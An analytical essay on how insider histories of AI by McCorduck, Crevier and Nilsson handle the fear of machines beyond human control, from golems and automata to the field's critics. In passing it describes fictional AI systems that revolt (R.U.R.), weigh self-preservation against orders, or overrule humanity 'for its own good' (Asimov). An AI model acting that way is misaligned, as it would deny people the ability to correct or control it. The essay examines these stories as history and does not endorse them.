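# How AI's Insider Histories and Memoirs Treat the Fear of Machines Beyond Human Control

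## The books, their authors and their closeness to the field

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things that require intelligence in people, such as reasoning, planning, recognizing what they see and using language. The field took its name in 1956, when the mathematician John McCarthy and a few colleagues held a summer meeting at Dartmouth College. Professional historians mostly ignored it for a long time afterwards, and the people who wrote its history had either worked in the field or were friends with its founders.

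An *insider history* is a history of AI whose author worked in the field or had close personal access to those who did. The main ones are Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979; second edition 2004), Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993), and Nils Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010; web version dated September 13, 2009). There are also memoirs. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, published his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, in 1991. Later memoirs came from researchers in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The founders also wrote about each other's lives. In *Allen Newell* (1997), a memoir written for the National Academy of Sciences about his closest collaborator, Simon remarks that Newell's scientific history is "partly my history also".

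| Work | Date | Author's position | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCorduck, *Machines Who Think* | 1979, second edition 2004 | Writer and teacher of English, married to a computer scientist | Taped interviews with the founders, early AI papers, literature |
| Crevier, *AI* | 1993 | Engineer with an MIT doctorate, professor, head of his own company | Interviews with leading researchers |
| Nilsson, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* | 2009 (web), 2010 (copyright) | AI researcher for fifty years | Published papers, archives, his own experience, comments from colleagues |
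| Memoirs | From 1991 | Founders, then researchers in deep learning | Memory, journals, personal papers |

A common view is that insider histories and memoirs of AI treat the fear of uncontrollable machines as myth and fiction, covering golems and Frankenstein's monster in the first chapter and engineering after that. Whether this is right matters because anyone who wants to know what the founders of AI believed about its dangers soon comes to rely on these books as evidence. For the same reason, it helps to know how each writer was connected to the field.

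### McCorduck among the founders

McCorduck was an *early chronicler*, a writer rather than an AI researcher, who recorded the field from its founders' own testimony. She first encountered AI in 1960 and soon worked on *Computers and Thought* (1963), the first book of readings in the field, though she later admitted she had barely understood its substance. She then worked at Stanford for one of the book's editors, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. By 1973 she was teaching English at the University of Pittsburgh. Her husband, the computer scientist Joseph Traub, was rebuilding the computer science department across town at Carnegie Mellon, where Simon and Allen Newell worked. Simon and Newell had written the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in mathematical logic, with the programmer Cliff Shaw.

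In her memoir *This Could Be Important* (2019), McCorduck tells how the book began. She and Traub were spending the summer of 1973 at Stanford, and she was looking for a new project. She first thought of a novel about the odd people she knew in AI, then of a history told by the people who were making it, while they were still alive. She supposed she could easily write it by interviewing a few of them and splicing the interviews together. She tried the idea on Traub on July 4 and on Feigenbaum five days later. Feigenbaum suggested that she follow the genealogy of ideas and the personalities rather than attempt very detailed analysis, and he arranged a lunch with McCarthy, who then ran Stanford's AI laboratory.

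John McCarthy tried to talk Pamela McCorduck out of writing her history, saying it was too soon because the major ideas had not yet emerged. After nearly four hours of talk, he shrugged and agreed to cooperate. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleague Raj Reddy also agreed. She suspected they did so partly to keep her busy in Pittsburgh, so that she would not persuade her husband, Joseph Traub, to leave. She then turned to the researchers in and around MIT: Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert, Joseph Weizenbaum, Joel Moses, Ed Fredkin and Claude Shannon, the reclusive founder of information theory.

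McCorduck found it harder to get money than interviews, and she needed it for travel and for transcribing the tapes. The Office of Naval Research called the project interesting and promised to think about it. The National Science Foundation objected that she was not a trained historian of science, and the National Endowment for the Humanities turned her down at once. Many years later she asked a historian of science why no one from the profession had been around in the early days. The historian told her, with some embarrassment, that they had not been sure AI would turn out to be important.

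The money eventually came from someone at MIT who wished to remain anonymous. McCorduck learned only after publication that it was Fredkin, whose private foundation supported oddball projects. She writes that the book would not exist without the money. One of the men she interviewed had therefore also paid for the interviews. This looks bad, but she did not know who the donor was while she was writing, so gratitude to him in particular could hardly have influenced the text. The ties she did know about probably mattered more. Her husband's colleagues were her subjects, Feigenbaum was a close friend, and she recalls her taped talks with Simon as full of loud laughter and shameless flirting.

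Because McCorduck was close to the field, researchers at the height of their careers spoke to her candidly for hours and answered questions nobody had asked them before. They also told her stories that no archive held, and one of them shows how fragile such evidence is. Feigenbaum told her that in January 1956 Simon had walked into a class and announced that over Christmas he and Newell had invented a thinking machine. McCorduck printed this word for word, and it became one of the best-known scenes in the history of the field. When she repeated it to Simon, he laughed in disbelief and asked whether he had really said that. The scene rests on the memory of one student, Feigenbaum, who told her about it some eighteen years later.

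McCorduck acknowledges that her closeness to the field also had drawbacks. She could not judge the science, so she gave the most exciting people she had ever met the benefit of the doubt. She shared their optimism, which she calls "impermeable", and the only adversaries she saw were scoffers who said that AI could never be done. This matters for how she would handle fear, because a writer whose opponents all insist that machines will never think has good reason to argue that they will, and much less reason to ask what they might do afterwards. Looking back in 2019, she could not explain how she had failed to see that AI would carry human flaws.

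McCorduck's friendships in the field continued after *Machines Who Think*. She dedicated *The Universal Machine* (1985) to the novelist Hortense Calisher and to Simon. Simon, one of the main characters in *Machines Who Think*, called it the most reliable source on the first couple of decades of AI. The publisher of the second edition uses his praise to advertise it and dates the praise March 2004, although Simon died in 2001. McCarthy was less complimentary. When someone asked him at an anniversary of his laboratory why computer scientists did not write their own histories, he answered that this was not their job, and added that the existing histories were not very good.

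A reviewer of *Machines who think* (2004) thought McCorduck brave for reprinting the 1979 text unchanged and putting everything new into an afterword. Readers can therefore compare what she wrote in 1979 with her later opinions.

### Crevier's business and Nilsson's fifty years

Crevier came to the subject from engineering and business. He took his doctorate at MIT in 1974 and founded an image-processing company called Coreco in 1979. When his history appeared, he was still working there and also taught at the University of Quebec's engineering school. His publisher, Basic Books, advertised Crevier's *AI* (dated 1992 in some library catalogues) as part intellectual history and part business history, based on extensive interviews with Minsky, Simon, Newell, Reddy and Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT.

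Four of those five people also helped McCorduck or gave her interviews. So if Crevier and McCorduck give the same account of what Simon or Minsky thought, the agreement may only mean that the same man told both of them the same thing, some fifteen or twenty years apart.

Crevier's book calls for a different sort of caution, since he earned part of his living from the technology whose prospects he was describing. An anonymous reviewer of *AI* for Publishers Weekly compared the book to a sermon for believers and felt that Crevier softened the shock of an intelligence greater than our own. A one-paragraph trade notice is weak evidence about the argument of a nearly 400-page book, but it shows that a reader in 1993 already expected a history of AI to deal with that shock.

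Nilsson had the longest career inside the field. In 1961 Charles Rosen persuaded him to join the Learning Machines Group at the Stanford Research Institute (later SRI International), and he afterwards became a professor at Stanford. In his preface he writes that he had taken part in the quest for artificial intelligence for fifty years, nearly the whole life of the field, and that an "insider" ought to try to tell its story. He thanks the organizations that had funded his research, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Navy, the Air Force and NASA. Their grants went to research projects, and nothing suggests that any agency paid for the history or asked for changes in it.

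McCorduck had tapes, while Nilsson had his colleagues, along with journal articles and archives that he could mostly read at his desk. He thanks many of the people he mentions in the book for helping with its research and writing. He also knew his subjects well enough to interview them for the record. He is the interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), and within the first minutes he asks about a Russian popular science book that McCarthy had read as a boy.

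Nilsson chose to write more about ideas and the programs that embodied them than about personalities, because he thought nobody could appreciate the history of AI without some grasp of how the programs worked. That makes his book by far the best of the three for learning what a given system did. But people's worries seldom leave a trace in a program, so a history built around programs will tend to include fewer of them, whatever its author thinks of those worries.

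### Newell's remark and Nilsson's reply

Nilsson closes his preface by quoting Newell, who wrote in 1982 that real histories of AI would come one day, but that the time was "certainly not yet". Nilsson adds, "Perhaps it is now," though he and Newell did not mean quite the same thing.

The remark comes from the opening page of Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1982), an essay that began as an answer to graduate students who wanted more historical perspective. Newell thought a real history would need time and as much objectivity as historians of science can muster. He argued that histories of science work best once it is clear which concepts have won, because the historian can then trace them back to the earlier ideas they came from. In a young field, nobody can yet tell which events were decisive. Until then, readers would have to make do with the connections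 that scientists record in their own prefaces, citations and acknowledgments. He named *Machines Who Think* as one of the few works that went further, though he noted that it did not set out to be professional history.

He was just as strict about himself. He called his essay grist for the historian's mill and warned, "Reader beware," describing himself as a partisan in some of the disputes he recounted, some of which were still going on.

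Nilsson's reply addresses the condition about time but does little to meet the one about objectivity. Twenty-seven years had passed, whole approaches had risen and fallen, and a writer in 2009 could see far more of the pattern than Newell could. But Newell was looking forward to the work of historians of science, and Nilsson presents himself two pages earlier as an insider. By Newell's standard, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* is, like Newell's essay, the testimony of a well-informed participant. Nilsson did write "perhaps", however, and he may have claimed only that the moment had come, not that his book was the history Newell had been waiting for.

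In his essay, Newell also set out to list every intellectual issue that he believed had been prominent in the field at one time or another. His table has 36 entries, counting issues that return in a later decade, and runs from mechanism versus purpose in the seventeenth century to the revival of neural systems around 1980. None of them is about whether machines might outgrow people or escape their control. The closest is "Replacing versus Helping Humans", which he dates from 1960. A founder of AI, trying to be complete, did not remember the danger as something his field had argued over. This doesn't show that nobody in the field thought about it, because the table records disputes and would leave out a belief that colleagues shared or kept to themselves.

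### Three fears and four questions

Talk of "the fear of machines" usually runs three worries together, and the histories treat them very differently.

*Surpassing* is the prospect that machines become more intelligent than people, whether or not this does any harm. In the 1970s, Fredkin described a version in which the machines do not rebel or hurt anyone. He expected fully developed AIs to find human beings dull and thought they might keep us as pets.

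*Loss of control* is the prospect that machines will act against human wishes and nobody will be able to stop or correct them. Nilsson touches on it when he writes that golems, the clay servants of Jewish legend, were sometimes difficult to control, like the sorcerer's apprentice's enchanted broom, which keeps fetching water until the house floods. The broom, which is not clever, does what the apprentice told it to do, and he does not know the spell to stop it.

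The remaining worry concerns *human misuse of machines or dependence on them*. In 1965 McCorduck watched a visiting Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, try out the Doctor program at Stanford, which imitated a psychotherapist by teletype. He knew he was typing to a computer, but within a few lines he was confiding his troubles about his wife and children, while graduate students stood around him trying not to stare. McCorduck wondered what a less sophisticated person would make of such a machine. The episode was unsettling because Yershov responded so readily to a program that had not surpassed him, was under control and worked as its designers intended.

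The distinction matters because an answer to one worry can leave the others untouched. A proof that computers will never match human intelligence would answer Fredkin's worry about pets, but it would not make the broom safer or the Doctor program less seductive. An off switch that always worked would deal with the broom, but people might still come to rely on machines they could turn off. An author who reports one fear and then replies to another can therefore seem to have answered the first when he has not.

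Four questions, put to each book in turn, show what its author did with these fears:

1. Where does the fear stand? Position tells a good deal about weight. In the web version of Nilsson's history the golems appear on page 20. A section on the possible consequences of human-level AI, meaning machines able to do most of what people do by using intelligence, starts on page 652 and takes up about four pages.
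2. Who voices it? It may be a founder speaking on tape, an outside critic, a character in a play, or the author. Nilsson places a section with the title "But Should We?" under the heading "Opinions from Various Onlookers", which tells the reader before any argument begins that the doubters stand outside the field.
3. How does the author answer it? Some answers are arguments, and others are jokes, reassurances about how far off the danger is, or remarks about the psychology of the person who is afraid. Sometimes the author simply moves on to the next topic.
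4. What is missing? This one takes evidence from outside the book, such as a warning that a founder had already published when the author sat down to write. Without it a reader cannot tell an author who left something out from one who had nothing to report.

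## The opening chapter of myths, automata and fiction

Many histories of AI start in ancient Greece, with a first chapter on legends, fiction and automata (self-moving figures, usually driven by clockwork), before they turn to the science. This opening owes a good deal to McCorduck. A reviewer in AI Magazine, whom she quotes on the website for the second edition of *Machines who think*, credited her with the template for most later histories, both the timeline and the larger story around it. Writers still use this template. Manning's *Old questions, new machines*, the first chapter of a popular introduction to AI, moves from myths and automata to Boole, Babbage, Lovelace and Turing, and Apprich begins a scholarly book with a mechanical duck and the golem of Prague.

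Critics who say that insider historians confine the fear of machines to myth and fiction usually have this opening chapter in mind. Nilsson's version is short enough to go through story by story.

### Nilsson's "Dreams and Dreamers"

Nilsson's first chapter is eight pages long in the web version, including notes. He says the quest for AI begins with dreams, as all quests do, then goes through those dreams in roughly chronological order.

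Hephaestus, the lame blacksmith god of the *Iliad*, builds golden attendants to help him get around. The sculptor Pygmalion carves an ivory woman, Galatea, and Venus brings her to life. Aristotle imagines looms that weave by themselves and observes that masters would then need no slaves, though Nilsson thinks Aristotle considered this an impossible fantasy. Ramon Llull, a Catalan mystic born in the thirteenth century, inscribes paper discs with the attributes of God and turns them to answer theological questions, hoping to convert Muslims by reason. Leonardo da Vinci sketches a mechanical knight that can sit up and open its jaw.

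Nothing goes wrong in the examples up to this point. Nilsson next gives golems four sentences, in which he remarks that they were sometimes difficult to control. He then turns to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who suggested in 1651 that automata might have an artificial life.

Nilsson mentions only that there was some difficulty with the golem, but the full story is much better. In the most famous version, which The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* retells, the sixteenth-century rabbi Judah Löw of Prague makes a clay figure and endows it with the power of his own mind. In many tellings he animates it by writing *emet*, the Hebrew for "truth", on its forehead. When the creature runs wild, he rubs out the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead". The story is about losing control of a creation, and it includes a way to shut the creation down.

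Nilsson gives well over a page to the duck that Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited in 1738, which flapped its wings, drank, ate grain and appeared to digest it. He quotes the inventor at length on its moving parts and repeats a magician's claim that the droppings were a gruel of green breadcrumbs prepared in advance. He also includes a photograph of a modern version in Grenoble. Nilsson spent his career building things that work, so he would naturally dwell on the duck, and his shorter treatment of the golem need not mean that he was avoiding it.

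He also describes Olympia, the singing doll in Offenbach's opera *The Tales of Hoffmann*. A poet falls in love with her and is embarrassed when someone smashes her. Olympia never disobeys anyone. The trouble is how readily the poet takes her for a person, and in this he resembles Yershov at the teletype.

### *R.U.R.* and the Three Laws

The Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labor. In Nilsson's summary, a factory on an island mass-produces Robots from a chemical substitute for protoplasm, the living matter of cells. Now and then a Robot throws down its work and gnashes its teeth. The managers treat this as a defect, while Helena, a visitor who wants to liberate the Robots, sees it as a sign of an emerging soul. Nilsson stops there and says he won't reveal the ending.

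The play introduced the word "robot", and in the ending he withholds, the Robots have revolted and wiped out humanity. In the last act, according to the plot summary at Book Excerptise, the Robots tell a man called Alquist that he is the only human left alive. Two Robots, Primus and another Helena, then fall in love and prove willing to protect each other's lives. Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

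Nilsson may have wanted to avoid spoiling the play. He warns readers that Čapek "did not look eagerly on technology", but he also quotes a 1935 newspaper column in which Čapek, writing about himself in the third person, refuses "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people. Čapek adds that life, love or rebellion could never awaken in their cogwheels, and that to think so would overvalue mechanics or insult life. A reader who doesn't know *R.U.R.* learns that Čapek rejected the idea of machines rebelling without having learned that the play contains a rebellion.

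Nilsson quotes the disclaimer without comment, but it is also weaker than it looks. Čapek was talking about cogwheels, and Nilsson's own description of the factory makes clear that the Robots have none. Čapek could deny that clockwork will ever rebel and still mean his play as a warning about the manufacture of workers. And if he was right that life can never awaken in a machine, his argument counts against the hopes of AI researchers at least as much as against the fears of their critics.

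The chapter finishes with Isaac Asimov. Nilsson explains that Asimov was tired of stories about destructive robots "such as Frankenstein's creation", and those four words are all that the chapter contains about Mary Shelley's novel. Asimov therefore gave his robots Three Laws, which Nilsson prints in full:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
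3. It must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

He adds the "zeroth" law, with which Asimov later extended the First Law to humanity as a whole.

Nilsson says that *I, Robot* consists of nine stories but doesn't describe their plots. In most of them, the laws of robotics don't work as intended. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium that they need to survive. Its makers have strengthened its instinct for self-preservation because it was expensive, and the selenium pool is dangerous to approach. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the weak order and the strong instinct balance, while the men run out of time.

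In the last story of Asimov's collection, Machines manage the world economy. They obey the First Law as they understand it, which means protecting humanity even from its own choices, and nobody can overrule them. In the closing lines, which the Open University uses in a course on AI, one character calls the situation horrible. The other replies that perhaps it is wonderful, since people can now avoid every conflict and only the Machines are inevitable. The story shows that people can lose control to machines that follow the laws. Readers who know the laws but not the stories will probably take the laws for a solution to the problem of control.

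Nilsson moves from legend to science in three sentences. He writes that the quest for artificial intelligence, "quixotic or not", begins with dreams like these, and that turning them into reality requires usable clues, of which there were fortunately many. In Chapter 2, "Clues", he looks for them in philosophy, logic, biology, psychology, statistics and engineering.

### McCorduck's Greeks and Hebrews

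McCorduck's first chapter, "Brass for Brain", is more than three times as long. She uses the legends to argue, as the contents pages of *Machines who think* summarize it, that twentieth-century AI is only the latest, though the most successful, instance of a long Western tradition and shares much with its ancestors. In 1977, two years before the book came out, she presented the same material to AI researchers in a talk on the history of the field at their international conference.

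In that talk McCorduck also began with the golden attendants of Hephaestus. She quoted Homer's lines about their intelligence, speech and strength, and how they learned to do things from the immortal gods. That last phrase took her breath away because a person who gives life to lifeless matter is behaving like a god. Some people consider this blasphemy. She traced their view to the Second Commandment's ban on graven images, which she placed slightly earlier than Homer.

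She called the two attitudes *Hellenic* and *Hebraic*. People with the Hellenic attitude are curious, enthusiastic and generally at ease with artificial minds, while those with the Hebraic attitude consider the idea fraudulent, wicked and even blasphemous. She later wrote on her website that the book begins with the dreams of the Greek poets and "the nightmares of the Hebrew prophets", and that both attitudes persisted.

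McCorduck quickly qualified her contrast between Hellenic and Hebraic attitudes. She said it was arbitrary when it came to actually doing AI, because plenty of devout Jews and Christians had no trouble with the idea. Llull was a Christian mystic who got his idea from an Arabic thinking machine called a *zairja*. Other well-known Christians reputedly owned brazen heads, talking automata that advised their makers. One legend has Thomas Aquinas so offended by the head belonging to his teacher Albertus Magnus that he burned it when Albertus died. McCorduck told this story with relish, then pointed out that Albertus outlived Aquinas by six years. She also let her listeners decide whether to call the Hellenic attitude positive and progressive or irresponsible, and the Hebraic one negative and backward or responsible.

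She thought the Hebraic attitude had usually prevailed in imaginative literature. Dr. Frankenstein came to regret creating an artificial intelligence, she said, although she conceded that the real story was more complicated. Later writers were mostly pessimistic about humanity's future beside artificial intelligences that were "by definition smarter, faster, and immune to human frailties". She was plainly describing the fear of being surpassed to a room full of AI researchers in 1977, but she attributed it to novelists. She also brought up Asimov's last robot story and, unlike Nilsson, described its ending, in which a paternalistic intelligence acts for our own good and makes us like it. She couldn't decide whether that was pessimistic or optimistic.

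The contrast, though memorable, blurs the difference between objecting to a machine because it is forbidden and objecting because it is dangerous. The Second Commandment prohibits images because people might worship them and God is jealous, and it does not suggest that the images might escape human control. Psalm 115 mocks idols as helpless, with mouths that cannot speak and eyes that cannot see. Frankenstein's creature kills people after his maker abandons him, and a reader can worry about that without believing that Frankenstein broke a commandment. A historian who classes both objections as religious makes a purely practical worry about control look religious too.

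The golem fits the scheme badly as well. In the legends its makers are rabbis, often the holiest of them, so it is an odd illustration of a Hebrew prohibition. The Wilson Quarterly recounts that when an Israeli research institute asked Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, to dedicate a new computer in the 1960s, he cheerfully named it "Golem Aleph", or Golem number one. McCorduck herself treated the golem fondly. She told the conference that several scientists in cybernetics and AI came from families that traced their descent from Rabbi Löw.

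Her own talk contradicts her remark that every opponent of AI was shocked by its blasphemy. Near the end she names the mathematician John von Neumann among the skeptics, and his doubts were scientific, not religious. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, he concluded in his last lectures that neurons mix analog and digital mechanisms and so are not truly equivalent to switches. She may have been joking about the blasphemy. But the contrast implies that someone who fears AI has inherited an old taboo, and a historian who believes this will be more inclined to explain where the fear comes from than to examine whether it is justified.

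McCorduck moves from legend to science more gradually than Nilsson does. Her website calls the old stories "tall tales" and says that a few farsighted scientists then saw how the computer could make the dream real. In the talk, however, she described people in between, who belong partly to legend and partly to science. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that nobody could say whether Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine would think until somebody built and tried it. In 1915 the Spanish inventor Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had chess machines that played endgames, though he would not claim they were thinking. Konrad Zuse wondered in wartime Berlin whether his computer could play a chess master.

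In her account, the fear had become a commercial concern by the 1950s. IBM dreaded publicity for its own chess program because customers who felt threatened by intelligent machines might stop buying computers.

### Histories with other beginnings

An author could easily begin a history of AI without myths or automata. The article in Communications of the ACM dates the history of AI, strictly interpreted, from 1955, when McCarthy used the words "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for the Dartmouth meeting. The publisher's description of Crevier's *AI* starts at about the same point, with ten young scientists who met in the summer of 1956 to consider whether a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Publishers write such descriptions to sell books, so this one is better evidence of how Basic Books presented the history than of how Crevier opened it. It does suggest that a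 history of AI could attract readers without starting from ancient legends.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who built reading machines for the blind, offers another alternative. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (Kurzweil, 1990) opens with a section called "The Second Industrial Revolution". According to a review in Amok Dispatch, the book begins with the history of automation and a brief discussion of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Kurzweil presents AI as multiplying mental abilities, as the first industrial revolution multiplied physical ones.

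A history that begins with the Luddites starts with real people who feared losing their living to machines, and nobody can dismiss that fear as a fairy tale. But most readers will already think the Luddites were on the losing side of history, so being compared to them may not be much better for someone who fears AI than being compared to Dr. Frankenstein. This opening also leaves out the fear that machines will surpass people or escape their control. A power loom can take a weaver's job without being cleverer than he is or disobeying its owner.

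In *Digital People*, the physicist Sidney Perkowitz (2004) gives legend and engineering a chapter each. The first is "The Virtual History of Artificial Beings", and the second covers what he calls the real history, which also begins with the ancient Greeks and continues to the early 1990s. Legend and engineering therefore develop in parallel, and neither is merely an early stage of the other. The separate chapters let readers distinguish what was imagined from what was built, without implying that people stopped imagining artificial beings once they began building them.

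### Whether the placement makes the fear look unscientific

The objection to opening with a chapter of myths is that readers who first meet the fear of uncontrollable machines in stories about talking statues will treat the fear as a myth too. The table compares what happens in the main stories with how the two historians used them.

| Story | What happens | Nilsson's first chapter | McCorduck's 1977 talk |
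|---|---|---|---|
| Golden attendants | They serve their maker well | First example | First example |
| Golem of Prague | A servant runs wild and its maker stops it | Golems in general, in four sentences | A reminder, since everyone knows it |
| *Frankenstein* | An abandoned creature kills | Four words in brackets | Main literary example of the Hebraic attitude |
| *R.U.R.* | Robots exterminate humanity | Ending withheld, author's disclaimer quoted | Absent |
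| Asimov's robots | The laws hold and people lose control | The laws without the stories | The last story, with its ending |
| Samuel Butler's letter | Machines become the superior race | Absent | Absent |

The table partly supports the charge against Nilsson. When he mentions a dangerous creation, he either keeps it very brief or pairs it with something comforting, as he does *R.U.R.* with the disclaimer and Frankenstein's creature with the Three Laws. His transition to science also favors hope. He goes on to collect clues about how to build an intelligent machine, but he doesn't ask whether philosophy or engineering might hold clues about how to keep one under control, even though he has just printed a set of laws for that purpose.

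The golden attendants are as mythical as the golem. If appearing in the opening chapter made an idea unscientific, the thinking machine would be unscientific too, and Nilsson and McCorduck don't believe that. They tell the legends because they believe science is making them come true. A reader who accepts this may well ask why only the pleasant legends should come true. Both writers also return to the dangers in their closing chapters, so they don't confine them to the chapter on myths.

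One omission, Samuel Butler's 1863 letter to a newspaper about the evolution of machines, is more revealing than the order of the chapters. Butler was then an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later became a novelist. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* quotes his prediction that in the course of ages "we shall find ourselves the inferior race". He thought machines would be to people as people are to horses and dogs, but he expected them to treat us kindly because they would depend on us. In this he anticipated Fredkin's remark about pets.

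Butler's letter is half a joke, but he does make an argument in it, extending Darwin's theory to machines and asking where their rapid improvement will end. Nilsson must have seen at least the letter's title, because he cites George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), which is named after it, for the remark that Hobbes was the patriarch of AI. Nilsson's chapter mentions Hobbes but not Butler. A few lines on Butler would have shown readers that someone had tried to reason about machines surpassing people before there were any computers. The chapter is short and Nilsson had to leave out a lot, so the omission doesn't prove that he had a motive for leaving Butler out.

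A different criticism concerns the border between myth and science. In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore (2020) analyzed articles on AI in Scientific American and New Scientist from the 1950s to the early 1970s. They concluded that the rise of AI went together with the construction of a powerful cultural myth of a machine that could simulate the human mind perfectly. Writers borrowed ideas from other fields to describe what the programs did, and excused current shortcomings by imagining that they would soon disappear. Natale and Ballatore also count the controversies over AI as part of the myth. In a later chapter, Ballatore and Natale argue that decades of dispute have helped keep the myth alive.

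"Myth" here means a story that gives a technology its meaning, a looser sense than Nilsson has in mind with Galatea. The finding is still awkward for any historian who stops discussing myth on page 26. If Natale and Ballatore are right, myth-making continued within the science, and the hopeful predictions were as much myths as the fearful ones.

In *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, the communication scholar Sue Curry Jansen (2022) studies the manifestos, program descriptions and interviews in which AI's founders explained their work. She writes of the movement's "mythopoetics" and of its "self-proclaimed descendants of Golem". McCorduck found those family trees charming, but Jansen thinks such grand stories drew attention away from the military, political and economic interests that promoted the research. An opening chapter of myths could have the same effect, because readers who see AI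 as part of a tradition going back to Hephaestus may not consider how Pentagon funding helps explain the field.

### The case for taking the myths seriously

Some readers draw the opposite lesson from the same legends, that the fear must be serious because it is so old. Adrienne Mayor, a folklorist and historian of ancient science at Stanford, has done more than any other historian to support this reading. Her *Gods and Robots* (2018) closely examines two figures whom Nilsson left out of his first chapter.

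One is Talos, a giant bronze man whom Hephaestus built to guard Crete. In Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines earliest concepts of artificial intelligence, robots in ancient myths*, she describes him marching around the island three times a day and hurling boulders at approaching ships. A tube from his head to his foot carried ichor, the life fluid of the gods. In one version, the sorceress Medea tricks him and drains it out. The other figure is Pandora, an artificial woman whom Zeus sent to punish mankind.

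Both myths come from the Greeks, which complicates McCorduck's contrast, because the people who supposedly welcomed artificial beings also imagined a killer robot and a manufactured woman who brings suffering into the world. The Economist's *Mechanical beasts and where to find them* notes that Mayor connects such myths to films like *Terminator* and to present debates about autonomous weapons. It also cites Aristotle's self-weaving looms as an early thought about technological unemployment, whereas Nilsson took the passage for a dream of automation. Aristotle's sentence supports either reading, since the slaves who would no longer be needed are also workers.

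Medieval legends are just as mixed. E. R. Truitt, in *Medieval Robots* (2015), finds that medieval people might attribute a talking head or a moving statue to skilled craftsmanship, to the influence of the stars or to demons. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction about intelligent machines and pairs each hope with a fear. The hope of a life without work goes with the fear of becoming obsolete, for example, and the hope of power over others with the fear that the machines will rise up. In their account, control separates the hope from the fear in each pair. That idea fits the golem better than the Greek and Hebrew labels do, because Rabbi Löw is glad of his servant until it stops obeying him.

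But an old fear isn't necessarily a sound one. People have feared comets and eclipses for thousands of years. Old stories also don't always express the worry that modern readers find in them. In *The Ancients' Tech Anxiety*, a review of *Gods and Robots* for The New Atlantis, Rubin (2019) doubts that the ancients shared the techno-utopian impulses that drive people today, and he finds Mayor's presentation impressionistic. Talos does exactly what Zeus wants and is dangerous only to the people he was built to attack, so he belongs with human misuse of machines. Pandora also does what her maker intends, and neither of them escapes anyone's control or outgrows its maker.

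People imagined dangerous artificial servants in myths long before anyone could build one, so the worry did not begin with Hollywood. But the myths can't establish whether a real machine would behave like Rabbi Löw's golem, because that depends on the machine.

Mayor, Natale and Ballatore, and Jansen all study texts, and none of them tested how an opening chapter of myths affects readers. Cave and Dihal came closer in *Scary Robots* (2019), a survey with Kate Coughlan of how the British public reacts to eight common stories about AI. Most of the stories caused more concern than excitement, but the survey didn't test whether a story's position in a history book changes how readers react to it. Testing that would require giving one group of readers a warning about machines in a chapter on legends and another group the same warning in a chapter on engineering, then asking both how seriously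 they took it.

Reviews are a poor substitute, since each records the reaction of one person who usually had opinions already. In 1984 Christianity Today's *If a machine learns to think, what will it have in mind?* called McCorduck the "head cheerleader" for the idea that man as we have defined him is obsolete. That reviewer, at least, came away from her books thinking there was something to worry about.

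## How the histories explain the critics who were afraid

Historians of AI place the fear of machines among the myths, but they also attribute it to the critic's own pride, religion, career or ignorance of computers.

The British mathematician Alan Turing tried to explain the critics' fear before the field had a name. In a 1950 paper on whether machines could think, he listed the objections he expected, including that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we had better hope machines can't think. He thought this feeling would be strong in intellectual people because they value the power of thinking more than others do. *Why does AI make you so angry?* reprints the lines in which he adds that the objection is too flimsy to need refuting and that "consolation would be more appropriate", perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

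Turing considered the argument that machines can't think because it would be terrible if they did, and joked that the people who made it needed consolation rather than a refutation. The joke was fair because the argument is mistaken, since terrible things happen all the time. But someone can also believe that machines will think one day and that this will be terrible. That person hasn't made the same mistake, and a historian who only consoles them hasn't addressed whether they are right.

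### McCorduck's "Resistance"

McCorduck devoted a part of her 1979 history, *Machines who think*, to the field's opponents. It is called "Resistance" and runs to about forty pages. According to the book's contents pages, in the chapter "Us and Them" she speculates about why AI "seems to provoke people to extremes" and introduces Mortimer Taube as "the first extremist". The other chapter is about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. She calls him the bitterest critic of AI and presents him as someone committed to a view who finds only what he expects to find, though she grants that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same.

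Neither Taube nor Dreyfus feared that machines would become too clever. Taube had directed research at the Library of Congress and built a successful computer-based data processing business. In *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), he searched the AI literature for hidden assumptions and concluded that the field was a scientific aberration, like astrology. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took him seriously enough to explain his main contention in print. Taube thought that experiments could not weed out bad work in a field about artifacts and logic, so outsiders had to criticize the whole enterprise. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) discusses the book as a contribution to the history and philosophy of science, which a reader who knew Taube only as an extremist would not expect.

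McCorduck doesn't take up the moral question until her thirteenth chapter, "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?", which starts almost a hundred pages after "Resistance" ends. She asks whether artificial intelligence can be created and, if it can, whether it should be. Separating the two questions makes sense, because a working machine would refute someone who says AI is impossible but would only add to the worries of someone who says it is wrong. But by then she has already presented the field's critics as extremists and closed minds. She has also said, in a chapter on robots, that the mobile robot Shakey entered "the hearts and fears of millions" thanks to scurrilous publicity, which blames journalists for the public's fear.

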